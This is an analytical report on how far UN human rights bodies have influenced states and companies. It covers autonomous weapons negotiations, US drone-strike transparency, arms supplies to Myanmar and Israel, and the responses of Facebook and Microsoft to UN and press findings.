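The Human Rights Committee returned to the subject in 2018, in its general comment 36 on the right to life. In paragraph 65, it told states to consider the right to life whenever they develop, buy, sell or use weapons. The Committee pointed out that autonomous weapons lack human compassion and judgement and raise hard questions about legal responsibility. It concluded that states should not develop them and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to comply with the right to life and other international law.

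The Committee's position is stronger than the following year's guiding principles because it covers policing as well as war, and because the Committee expects proof before deployment, much as Heyns had. It is weaker than a ban because a state can claim to have the proof, and the Committee did not specify which tests a weapon should pass or who should judge the results.

Russia, the United States and Israel have all opposed binding new rules, but they have already accepted the treaty that the Committee was interpreting. In principle, the Committee can ask each of them about autonomous weapons when it next reviews their records. The United States would probably answer, as it does on surveillance, that the treaty does not cover its actions abroad, where it would be most likely to use such weapons. No government has publicly cancelled or altered a weapon because of paragraph 65.

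The Council itself was slower to return to the issue. In resolution 51/22, adopted in October 2022, it asked its Advisory Committee, 18 experts who do research for it, to study the human rights implications of new military technology. The committee delivered the study in 2025, when the expert group under the weapons convention had already used most of its time. A year later, that group dropped the wording that would have brought human rights law into its text. The study had no visible effect on the governments that removed the wording, though it may help others that want to restore it.

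### Large majorities in New York

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution there. Since 2023 Austria has led resolutions on autonomous weapons, and most states have voted for them.

| Date and stage | In favour | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views |
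| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up consultations in New York |
| November 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Asked the convention's parties to finish the elements of an instrument |

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly, so the lower figure for 2025 does not show that support fell. More importantly, the United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the third. Russia voted against all three.

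The UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarised the views states had submitted, including their definitions, concerns and proposals for next steps. The 2025 text went a little further by calling for work "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted. In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

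A vote for consultations commits a government to very little, so these totals are limited evidence of support for stronger measures. Support can fall quickly when a text makes a firmer demand of powerful states. In 2025 the Assembly voted by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for informal exchanges about military AI in general. On the same day, only 118 states supported a demand for human control over nuclear command systems, with 9 against and 44 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Nuclear weapons divide states for other reasons too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the 163 might hesitate over a treaty with specific prohibitions.

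### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's report. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In September, 76 states had said they supported negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of all parties, which would have been enough to win a simple majority vote.

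There was no vote. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding commitment. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. Ukraine, which Russia has been attacking with drones for years, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

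Delegates reached a compromise on 21 November after overnight talks. A group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC, however, regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

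Nakamitsu had some reason to be satisfied, because the earlier group was mandated only to prepare elements of a possible instrument, and the new one is supposed to produce the instrument itself. But the states that objected in 2026 can object again in 2028. Thirteen years after Heyns's report, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so no UN human rights body can claim to have changed the binding law on them.

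The majority could still take the question to the General Assembly. States did this in 2013, when three governments blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the negotiating conference and the Assembly adopted it by vote within days. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would bind only the states that joined it, but it could still influence others if it made such weapons harder to buy, finance or defend in public. The drafters could also put human rights law and policing back into the text.

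### What armies have done

The best candidate for a change in state practice came before Heyns's report, so the report cannot have caused it. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force. It barred the development and fielding of some autonomous weapons unless they went through special procedures. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it in effect the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, but noted that senior officials could waive it. Heyns praised the directive and hoped that other countries would follow.

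Responding to Heyns's report in the 2013 Council debate, France said that it did not have weapons that could fire independently and did not intend to acquire any. This put a useful commitment on record, but France presented it as its existing position, so it is not evidence of a change. Heyns warned at the time that such intentions might not last, since armies had used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance before arming them. No major military power made the change he wanted, so the evidence on state practice does not reach even the grade of "timing only".

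Military pressure, however, has favored autonomous weapons. Heyns had predicted that armies would want weapons that could keep fighting after losing contact with their operators. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which gives each side a strong reason to let software finish the attack. The dispute has also reached AI companies, including Anthropic, whose talks with the Pentagon broke down this year partly over autonomous weapons.

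On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, called for the "urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement". He spoke after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, according to Gizmodo's *UN Human Rights Chief Says a ‘Handful of Men’ Have ‘Almost Unlimited’*. Before the Review Conference, his office questioned whether machines could make the judgements that the law requires. It also warned that unless states prohibited weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could get hold of them. The conference opened ten weeks after his speech, and the states that opposed a binding treaty did not change their position.

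The reports of the three deaths are serious, but outsiders will find it hard to establish how autonomous the drones were. In many drone attacks, a pilot chooses the target and software steers only the last few hundred metres. If the software chose the target as well, the wreckage might look much the same. Investigators would need the drone's code or its mission records, and the army that launched it has strong reasons to keep both secret. Anyone checking compliance with a future treaty would face the same problem, which is one reason Alston wanted recording systems in these weapons from the start.

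## What effect have UN bodies had on drone strikes and arms transfers?

UN experts asked the United States to explain the legal basis for its drone strikes, investigate civilian deaths and publish the numbers. It began to publish totals in 2016, but the next president cancelled the requirement less than three years later. There is stronger evidence that a special rapporteur's work on Myanmar had an effect. The army's purchases from companies in Singapore fell by about 90% around the time he exposed them. However, he was not the only cause, and the army's purchases from Thailand doubled.

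### What UN experts asked about drones

The drones in this dispute had human operators, sometimes thousands of miles away, unlike the autonomous weapons that Heyns wanted to stop. The dispute was about whom a government may kill, and where. In an armed conflict, the laws of war allow an army to kill an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, and to accept some civilian deaths. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows deadly force only to stop an immediate threat to life when nothing else will. A missile fired at an al-Qaida commander asleep in his house may therefore be lawful in a war and unlawful in a country at peace. The United States considered itself at war with al-Qaida and its allies without any clear geographical limit, so it could apply the looser rules far from a battlefield.

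In October 2009, Philip Alston told a UN committee that nobody could judge the American strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan without knowing the legal basis for each target, the precautions taken and the checks made afterwards, according to UN News' *UN rights expert voices concern over use of unmanned drones* (2009). Alston (2010) wrote in *Study on targeted killings* that the CIA had reportedly carried out more than 120 drone strikes since its first, in Yemen in 2002, but he could not verify the number. Estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan ranged from about 20, according to unnamed American officials, to many hundreds.

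Alston did not want to ban drones. He thought a missile fired from a drone was legally no different from one fired from a helicopter. But he worried that governments would stretch the rules on whom they could kill because drones put none of their own soldiers at risk. He also doubted that better cameras would fix poor intelligence. In Afghanistan he had found that even troops on the ground often misunderstood what local people told them.

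Alston asked states to name the rules of international law they relied on, explain why they killed people instead of capturing them, describe their safeguards, and publish the number of civilians killed. He also wanted them to disclose how they investigated possibly unlawful strikes. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court had already required an independent investigation after every targeted killing. Alston noted later reports that the army had broken the court's conditions, though Israeli officials denied this.

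Ben Emmerson, a British lawyer who held the UN mandate on counter-terrorism and human rights, took up these demands in a 2013 report to the United Nations General Assembly. He urged the United States to clarify its legal position, declassify as much as it could, and release its own casualty data and the method behind it. He also proposed a general rule that a state must promptly investigate and publicly explain itself whenever there is a plausible indication that it has killed civilians. This threshold is low, but relatives could rarely meet a higher one because the government usually holds the video and the intelligence.

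Emmerson was more cautious about the law. He found no clear international consensus on how imminent an attack must be before a state can act in self-defence, or on whether a war with an armed group can extend across borders. He accepted that drones could reduce the risk to civilians if their users strictly obeyed the laws of war.

In a 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Emmerson applied his rule to 37 strikes and found that 30 of them required a public explanation. One had killed a 68-year-old woman in north-western Pakistan in October 2012. According to her relatives, she was picking vegetables in a field, some distance from any road or building. Emmerson did not find that these strikes were unlawful, because the governments that might have carried them out held most of the evidence.

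He pointed out that the United States had already met his standard once. After a helicopter attack in Afghanistan reportedly killed up to 23 civilians in February 2010, it published much of the military's investigation, which found that the crew of a drone watching the road had given misleading information. Pressure from UN staff near the scene can also change an official account. When a drone strike hit a vehicle in eastern Afghanistan in September 2013, the international force at first denied that it could have killed civilians. After the UN mission in the country pressed it to look again, the force confirmed that a woman and a child had died, but it did not publish its investigation.

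### What changed in American drone policy

The State Department's legal adviser had publicly defended the strikes before Alston's study appeared in May 2010, citing self-defence and the armed conflict with al-Qaida, the Taliban and "associated forces". Alston called this an important start, but the adviser did not say who could be targeted or what happened after a mistake. The speech may have been partly a response to questions Alston had asked the previous autumn, but the evidence shows only that it came after them.

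President Obama went further in May 2013, when he announced guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required near-certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. This was stricter than the laws of war, which allow some civilian deaths. Emmerson's reports came later, so they cannot have prompted the guidance, and Alston's study was already three years old. The guidance was a policy that a president could change, and Emmerson could not tell whether it applied on active battlefields.

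The US executive order of 1 July 2016 came closest to meeting the UN's requests. It told agencies to investigate incidents involving civilian casualties, acknowledge US responsibility and keep in contact with NGOs working in combat zones, according to the American Society of International Law. It also required an annual public summary of strikes and deaths outside areas of active hostilities. The first figures covered 473 strikes and counted between 2,372 and 2,581 "combatants" killed, according to Hiiraan Online's *U.S. Reveals Death Toll From Airstrikes Outside War Zones*.

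| What the UN experts asked for | What the United States did by July 2016 | What happened in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated legal basis | Officials gave a general justification | The revocation did not concern this |
| Civilian casualty figures | Obama required annual totals for strikes outside active war zones | President Trump revoked the requirement |
| Investigations | Obama told agencies to review incidents and acknowledge responsibility | This part of the order remained |

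The annual figures were totals, so a family in Pakistan could not tell from them whether the United States had counted a dead relative as a civilian, as a combatant or not at all. Emmerson had asked for an explanation of each strike because only that would let families, or anyone else, challenge the official account.

The opening section of *Executive Order 13732* (Obama, 2016) based the policy on American interests, values and legal obligations. The White House presented it as a continuation of the 2013 guidance, according to the text republished by Small Wars Journal. But the UN reports had come first, and American campaigners had used them. In August 2010, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union published a statement by Alston that accused the United States of claiming an "ill-defined license" to kill. The group had also been using freedom of information law to seek the CIA's legal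 justification. The UN experts therefore plausibly contributed to the order, but it is not clear that Obama would have acted differently without them.

Trump's order removed only the section on annual reports (Federal Register, 2019). Some casualty reporting continued because Congress had required it separately. But these reports left out critical information that the annual summary had included, according to Human Rights First's *President Trump Revokes Reporting Requirement on Lethal Strikes*. The summary had covered strikes by every part of the US government, including the CIA, which had carried out most of the strikes in Pakistan.

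Only the reporting that Congress had written into law survived the change of president. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. UN experts who want the government to keep publishing casualty figures after a sympathetic administration leaves office would therefore do better to persuade legislators than the White House, though legislators usually act more slowly.

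### The strike on General Soleimani

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in Iraq. Agnès Callamard, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, examined the strike in a report to the UN Human Rights Council that year. She called it the first known case of a state claiming self-defence to justify attacking another state's official in a third country. She concluded that the United States had violated Iraq's territorial integrity by acting without Iraq's consent, and had given no evidence that an attack was imminent.

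Her larger worry was that governments had grown used to the arguments for killing suspected terrorists abroad and would now use them to justify killing one another's generals. She also criticised Iran for citing past incidents to justify its own strikes on 8 January, because a state may use force to defend itself but not to retaliate.

Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, called Callamard's conclusions "spurious", according to The Iran Primer's *UN*. He said the strike was self-defence after escalating attacks by Iran and the militias it supported. Her report did not change the official American position.

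Callamard had little help from other governments. States that use force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, and she cited research showing that the Council had formally responded to only about a tenth of the reports it received between 1945 and 2018. The Council had questioned the legality of a targeted killing abroad only once. Callamard denied that silence amounts to consent, since a government may keep quiet because it is afraid, indifferent or was never sent the report. But a state that carries out a targeted killing abroad can reasonably expect few consequences.

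### How Myanmar's army bought its supplies

Tom Andrews, the UN special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported in the Human Rights Council's *The Billion Dollar Death Trade* (2023) that Myanmar's army had imported at least $1 billion of weapons, raw materials and equipment since seizing power in February 2021, including goods with both civilian and military uses. The Irrawaddy lists the largest sources as Russia ($406 million), China ($267 million), Singapore ($254 million) and India ($51 million), followed by Thailand.

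Singapore's place on the list was surprising because its government opposed arms sales to Myanmar. Andrews found no evidence that the government was involved in the trade or knew about it. Private dealers in Singapore were shipping supplies that, in his view, kept the Myanmar army's own weapons factories running, according to Global Issues' *UN rights expert exposes $1 billion ‘death trade’ in arms for Myanmar* (2023).

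The UN Human Rights Council's follow-up report a year later, *Banking on the Death Trade* (2024), compares two financial years, each running from April to March, to check what had changed.

| Seller's country of registration | 2022–23, $ million | 2023–24, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 60 | 120 | +100% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 140 | 80 | −43% |
| Singapore | 110 | 10 | −91% |
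| Russia | 25 | 10 | −60% |
| India | 15 | 15 | None |
| Other or unknown | 5 | 1 | −80% |
| **Total** | **377** | **253** | **−33%** |

Andrews rounded the country figures to protect his sources and gave nearly all of them as minimums, so they add up to less than the totals and the percentages are approximate. The table also covers only purchases through banks, while the $1 billion included barter and cash, so the two reports are not comparable.

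Sales from Singapore fell by about $100 million, and sales from Thailand rose by about $60 million. If all the new Thai sales replaced Singaporean ones, the army recovered about 60 per cent of what it had lost from Singapore. Some probably did, because Thai companies began to supply the parts for Mi-17 and Mi-35 helicopters that Singaporean companies had supplied, and some of the same dealers had registered new firms in Thailand. But some Thai sales may also have replaced supplies from China or Russia. The Thai increase equalled about a third of the total drop across all the countries where sales fell.

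More than half of the second year's purchases, $141 million of the $253 million, came in the last three months, January to March 2024. From April to December 2023 the army bought only about $37 million of supplies a quarter, compared with an average of $94 million a quarter the year before, but its purchases then rose well above the old level. Andrews could confirm only that the authorities had approved the payments from January to March, though he thought that most or all of them probably went through. If he was right, the restrictions disrupted the army's purchases for less than a year.

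The same uncertainty affects the figures for Thailand. Thai banks handled more than $120 million in the second year, but this includes over $70 million that the army's administration approved for Siam Commercial Bank in the final quarter. Without those payments, the Thai total would have been about $50 million, slightly less than the year before.

### Why sales from Singapore fell

The number of companies in Singapore that supplied Myanmar's army fell from 81 to six, and Andrews credits an investigation that Singapore's government opened after his 2023 paper. But in *MFA Spokesperson's Comments on the Report of the United Nations Special Rapporteur* (2024), Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said his findings showed that Singapore's own policy was working. It pointed to the central bank's talks with banks since February 2021, closer checks after an international anti-money-laundering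 body blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022, and new guidance on sanctions in August 2023. The ministry did not mention an investigation, and it asked Andrews for "specific and actionable information" about the leads in his new report.

The banking figures partly support the ministry. United Overseas Bank, a Singaporean bank, accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in payments through Singapore. It handled more than $180 million of the army's purchases in the first year and none in the second, which began on 1 April 2023, before Andrews published his paper on 17 May. The bank may have heard about his research in advance, but it cannot have been reacting to the published findings.

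Campaigners and the United States also applied pressure. The campaign group Justice for Myanmar had named 38 Singapore-based companies in 2022, according to The Diplomat's *Thailand Is the Myanmar Military's Gateway to the Global Financial System* (2024). In June 2023 the United States imposed sanctions on two of Myanmar's state-owned banks. Kasikorn Bank in Thailand told Andrews that it had cut off both banks because of the sanctions, and its share of the trade fell from over $35 million to less than $5 million.

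The 2023 paper therefore plausibly contributed to the fall in sales from Singapore. It probably affected the companies and the banks still handling payments more than it affected United Overseas Bank. The ministry did cite one UN document as a basis for its policy, a General Assembly resolution of June 2021 that called on states to prevent the flow of arms into Myanmar. The Assembly is not a human rights body, but its resolution helped Andrews, because he could show Singapore's government that companies on its territory were defeating a policy it had already announced. Thailand had no such policy, so he had to ask it to adopt one.

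Andrews's letters to banks achieved less. He wrote to more than 100 and received 36 replies, all claiming effective due diligence. Eight of the banks that replied had processed payments for the army's supplies. The army hid its purchases behind other companies, and Andrews found nothing to suggest that the banks knew what the payments were for. DBS, another Singaporean bank, had blocked some payments but missed others. He concluded that checking individual payments was not enough, and asked banks to stop handling any commercial business for Myanmar's state-owned banks.

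None of this made civilians in Myanmar safer in the short run. In the six months before the 2024 report, air strikes on civilian targets increased fivefold. The army was losing ground to resistance forces and still had aircraft, bombs and fuel. Buying fewer spare parts may eventually reduce flights, but it does little about weapons the army already has.

### The call to stop arming Israel

On 5 April 2024 the Human Rights Council called on all states to stop supplying Israel with weapons, ammunition and other military equipment. It adopted the resolution by 28 votes to 6, with 13 abstentions, according to UN News (2024). Since at least 2018 the Council had made a narrower request, asking states not to transfer arms that they suspected Israel might use to violate human rights.

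The United States and Germany, both major arms suppliers to Israel, voted against the resolution, along with Argentina, Bulgaria, Malawi and Paraguay. Among the other European Union members on the Council, Belgium, Finland and Luxembourg voted for it, while France, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania abstained, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNHRC calls for arms embargo against Israel, asks it to prevent genocide* (2024). The article also reported that the resolution did not mention Hamas or condemn its attack of 7 October 2023. That omission has no bearing on whether a particular arms shipment is lawful, though critics could cite it as a sign of bias.

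The resolution gave governments little help in deciding on export licences, because a general call for an embargo does not show what Israel is likely to do with a particular item, such as an aircraft part or a shipment of shells. Middle East Eye's *UN Human Rights Council calls for suspension of arms sales to Israel* reports that the resolution also asked UN investigators to examine direct and indirect arms transfers to Israel, including components, and to analyse their legal consequences. That request may have been more useful to governments.

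If a supplier suspended its sales soon after the resolution, it would still be hard to credit the Council. The resolution cited the International Court of Justice's January order in a case about Gaza. The court had found that the rights claimed under the Genocide Convention were plausible and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to them, but it had not ruled on whether genocide was taking place. A government or judge who wanted to stop an export would probably rely on the court, because its rulings carry more legal authority than the Council's resolutions.

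Andrews could embarrass Singapore because its government opposed the trade and hadn't known about it. The main governments that arm Israel already know about the sales, because they approve them, and they defend them in public. A UN body therefore has to persuade them to change a policy they support. In September 2026 Volker Türk was still calling for action against arms transfers that could contribute to violations of international law in the West Bank, according to Global Issues' *AI*.

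## When have technology companies changed course after a UN body named them?

Facebook banned the head of Myanmar's army within hours of a UN report in August 2018 and cited the report as a reason. The evidence of UN influence is weaker in the other cases. In 2020 the UN published its first list of companies with links to Israeli settlements, and about 90 of the 112 companies on it were still listed in 2025. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, twelve weeks after a UN special rapporteur criticised the company, but it credited a newspaper and did not mention the UN.

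### What UN investigators found about Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an assault on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. The Human Rights Council had set up a fact-finding mission on the country a few months earlier. In March 2018 the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook", according to TRT World's *UN investigators cite Facebook role in Rohingya crisis* (2018). Yanghee Lee, the special rapporteur on Myanmar, said Facebook had turned into a beast.

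The mission was more careful in its written report, published on 27 August 2018. The investigators called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. They did not claim to know how far posts had led to violence, and wanted someone independent to examine that question. They also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone, which outsiders needed to judge whether the company was doing enough.

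Another part of the report had a faster effect. The mission named Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, and five other officers as priorities for criminal investigation. It also quoted one of his own Facebook posts, from September 2017, about "Bengali" aliens trying to seize land. ("Bengali" is the army's word for the Rohingya.)

### What Facebook removed

Facebook announced the same day that it was banning 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing and the army's television network. Reuters reported that Facebook had never before banned a country's military or political leaders, and that those banned could not appeal. Facebook (2018) said that international experts, most recently the fact-finding mission, had found evidence that many of the 20 had committed or enabled serious human rights abuses.

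In total it removed 71 accounts and Pages, which almost 12 million people followed, for two different reasons.

| Reason for removal | Facebook accounts | Instagram accounts | Pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the 20 banned people and organisations | 6 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Part of a covert network spreading the army's messages | 12 | 0 | 46 | 58 |

The UN report explains only the removals in the top row. Facebook attributed the other 58, about four-fifths of the total, to its own investigation of Pages that posed as independent news and opinion. These Pages broke a rule against misleading people about who runs an account, regardless of what they published. Facebook could hardly have done all this work in an afternoon, so it had probably been preparing some of the removals before the mission published its report.

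Later removals had even less to do with the UN. In October 2018 Facebook took down 13 more Pages, with about 1.35 million followers, after a New York Times investigation found that the army was running Pages that claimed to offer beauty tips and entertainment (Fleishman, 2018). Facebook thanked the newspaper for sharing its findings. In December it removed another 425 Pages after investigating further itself. Only six of the 490 Pages it removed in these three rounds that year belonged to people or bodies it had banned with reference to the mission. That count understates the mission's role, since a commander-in-chief's Page matters more than one posing as a beauty magazine, but Facebook would probably have removed most of the network without the mission.

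Facebook's ban on the generals is a documented case of the UN mission's influence. Facebook had let Min Aung Hlaing keep his account throughout the year after the assault began, so it probably would not have banned him that Monday without the mission's report.

### What the ban left undone

Facebook admitted in the same statement that it had been "too slow to act". Researchers and Myanmar activists had been warning the company for years that people were using its platform to spread hatred of Muslims. It removed the generals from the platform months after the refugees had arrived in Bangladesh.

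The mission had also recommended that Facebook and other platforms use international human rights law as the basis for deciding what to remove, and that they allow an independent examination of how people had used them to incite violence (reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*). Facebook had commissioned a human rights impact assessment earlier in 2018 from the consultancy BSR, which published it that November. Facebook accepted its conclusion that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence offline. Darusman's statement in March plausibly contributed to this, alongside pressure that spring from Myanmar groups and members of the US Congress. But Facebook chose and paid the assessor, so the exercise only partly met the mission's request.

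Facebook adopted a human rights policy in March 2021 that names the UN Guiding Principles as its standard. Like NSO Group's policy, this counts as documented influence of the principles but is weak evidence about conduct. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted test advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved the advertisements, which the group withdrew before anyone could see them.

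Facebook was also slow to share evidence. It had promised to preserve data from the accounts it removed, which mattered because the mission had treated the general's posts as evidence against him. Nearly two years later, the head of a separate UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar complained that Facebook had not handed over material it had promised. The company made a first delivery later that month. Facebook also opposed a request by The Gambia, which had brought a genocide case against Myanmar, for an American court to order the company to release records.

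The mission's work influenced Facebook again after the army seized power in February 2021. Facebook (2021) banned the armed forces from its platforms indefinitely and barred companies linked to them from advertising. The coup prompted the decision, but Facebook used the mission's 2019 report on the army's business interests as "the basis" for deciding which companies to bar. It could apply the report directly because the mission had named the businesses.

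### The list of companies linked to Israeli settlements

In 2016, the Human Rights Council asked for a database of companies involved in Israeli settlements. OHCHR lists a company if it has helped build or maintain the settlements, or profited from them, through one of a set of activities. Trading with Israel is not enough on its own. The activities include surveillance, supplying equipment for construction or for demolishing Palestinian homes, and using the land's natural resources for business, according to GCHRAGD's *High Commissioners Report on the Database of Business Enterprises* (2025), a summary by a Geneva human rights centre.

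OHCHR published the first list in February 2020, with 112 companies, most of them Israeli. In 2023 it removed 15 and added none, leaving 97. The September 2025 update has 158 companies from 11 countries (OHCHR, 2025), and 68 of them are new (Le Poidevin, 2025). The other 90 were on the earlier list, so OHCHR must have removed seven of the 97.

*UN identifies 158 firms linked to Israeli settlements* (Larson, 2025) reports that Alstom, a French train manufacturer, and Opodo, a travel website, were among the companies removed from OHCHR's list in 2025. Airbnb, Booking.com and Motorola Solutions remained on it. A removal means that OHCHR no longer considers the company involved, but it does not show why the company stopped. Firms have good reasons to keep quiet about that or to give a commercial explanation. General Mills, an American food company that OHCHR removed in 2023, had sold its share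 of an Israeli joint venture the year before. It attributed the sale to its global business strategy and denied campaigners' claims that they had caused it. On this evidence, the removals rate no higher than "timing only".

Airbnb announced a change of course, then abandoned it before OHCHR named the company. In November 2018 it said it would remove about 200 listings in West Bank settlements. OHCHR was already screening companies for the database, and Human Rights Watch was about to publish a report on Airbnb's settlement listings, so either may have influenced the decision. Property owners and others then sued Airbnb in the United States and Israel. In April 2019 Airbnb settled the American cases and kept the listings, promising to give its profits from them to humanitarian groups. When OHCHR put Airbnb on its first list ten months later, the company did not change its policy.

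The database puts little pressure on companies to withdraw quickly. Being listed carries no legal penalty, and many of the Israeli firms would lose a large part of their business if they left the settlements. OHCHR is supposed to update the list every year, but had released it only three times in almost a decade, as Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, complained in 2025. A company that pulled out just after the 2023 update would have waited more than two years for OHCHR to remove it from the list.

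OHCHR gives companies 60 days to respond before it lists them in its database of businesses with ties to Israeli settlements. Eighteen supplied further information for the 2025 update, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The Citizen's *More than 150 companies have ties to Israeli settlements, UN database shows* reports Israel's argument that the list vilifies companies for doing legal business. The activities may well be legal under Israeli law, but that does not settle whether they meet the Guiding Principles. The International Court of Justice also ruled in 2024 that Israel's presence in the occupied territory is unlawful.

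### Albanese's report on the technology companies

Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, went much further than the database. Her report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese, 2025), accused arms makers, banks, universities and technology firms of enabling Israel's occupation and what she calls its genocide in Gaza. She compiled a file of about 1,000 organisations from more than 200 submissions. She sent her allegations to more than 45 of those named in the report, and 18 replied.

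Her allegations against the technology firms vary a good deal in detail:

- IBM has run the central database of Israel's population authority since 2019, which lets the government collect and use Palestinians' biometric data. Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran it before IBM, and its Israeli subsidiary still provides servers.
- Alphabet, which owns Google, and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract in 2021, called Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government.
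- Microsoft supplied the army with cloud and AI services through its Azure platform when the army's own system became overloaded in October 2023.
- Palantir, an American data analysis company, expanded its support for the army after October 2023. Albanese found "reasonable grounds to believe" that it had also supplied predictive policing technology and a platform that helps to automate battlefield decisions.

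Albanese concluded that companies have at least a presumptive duty to withdraw "totally and unconditionally" from any dealings connected with the occupation. A company that accepted her legal conclusions would have to do far more than tighten a contract, and would also have to accept that Israel was committing genocide, which Israel denies. She argued that due diligence would have led the companies she named to leave long ago, but most of them would dispute the premise.

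Microsoft relied on a statement from that May, in which it had described its relationship with Israel's defence ministry as a standard commercial one (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also said there that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Windows Central's *A UN Human Rights Council report lists Microsoft among big tech companies* compared this position with Albanese's allegations and noted that Microsoft had not published the details of either review. The US government imposed sanctions on Albanese within days of her presenting the report.

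### Why Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

On 6 August 2025, five weeks after Albanese's report, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language outlet published an investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the American NSA. The unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, were on servers in the Netherlands. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives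 by helping to prevent attacks.

Microsoft told the reporters it had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls. Nine days later it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, saying the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he announced that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry, because the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He thanked the Guardian but did not mention Albanese or any UN body. Microsoft's cybersecurity work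 for Israel continued.

Smith also said Microsoft had needed the Guardian's reporting because it does not look at customers' content in such an investigation. It checked its own accounts, documents and messages, but some of the newspaper's sources were outside the company and, he said, knew things it could not find out for itself. That explanation is convenient, since the leaked documents described daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit. But it does show that the company was prepared to act on a newspaper's reporting and its own records.

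Staff and investors had been pressing Microsoft for months. Microsoft said in its May statement that employees' concerns were one reason for the earlier review. That month, an engineer interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to accuse the company of killing Palestinians. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it checked for misuse of its AI tools. They could embarrass the company but not outvote other shareholders, because their combined $80 million in shares was less than 0.003 per cent of its value of over $3 trillion. Staff protest very likely made Microsoft quicker to investigate in August, but it had not been enough to change the company's course in May, when Microsoft investigated and cleared itself.

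The UN report's grade here is "timing only" because the investors did not cite it. They wrote of "serious allegations of complicity in genocide" in the same month that Albanese published it, and some of them had probably read it. A citation would have raised the grade to "plausible contribution". The report also drew mostly on existing information about Microsoft. Its footnotes on the company cite earlier reporting by the Guardian and +972 Magazine, as well as Microsoft's own statement.

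The effect on Palestinians is less certain than the effect on Microsoft. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands soon after the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If the transfer went ahead, the surveillance continued with a different supplier, much as Myanmar's army found new sellers in Thailand.

### Five conditions compared

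Five conditions help explain why the companies responded so differently. Although the Guardian's investigation is not a UN finding, the table includes it because it concerned the same company as Albanese's report at almost the same time.

| Condition | Myanmar mission, 2018 | Settlement database | Albanese on Microsoft, July 2025 | The Guardian on Microsoft, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
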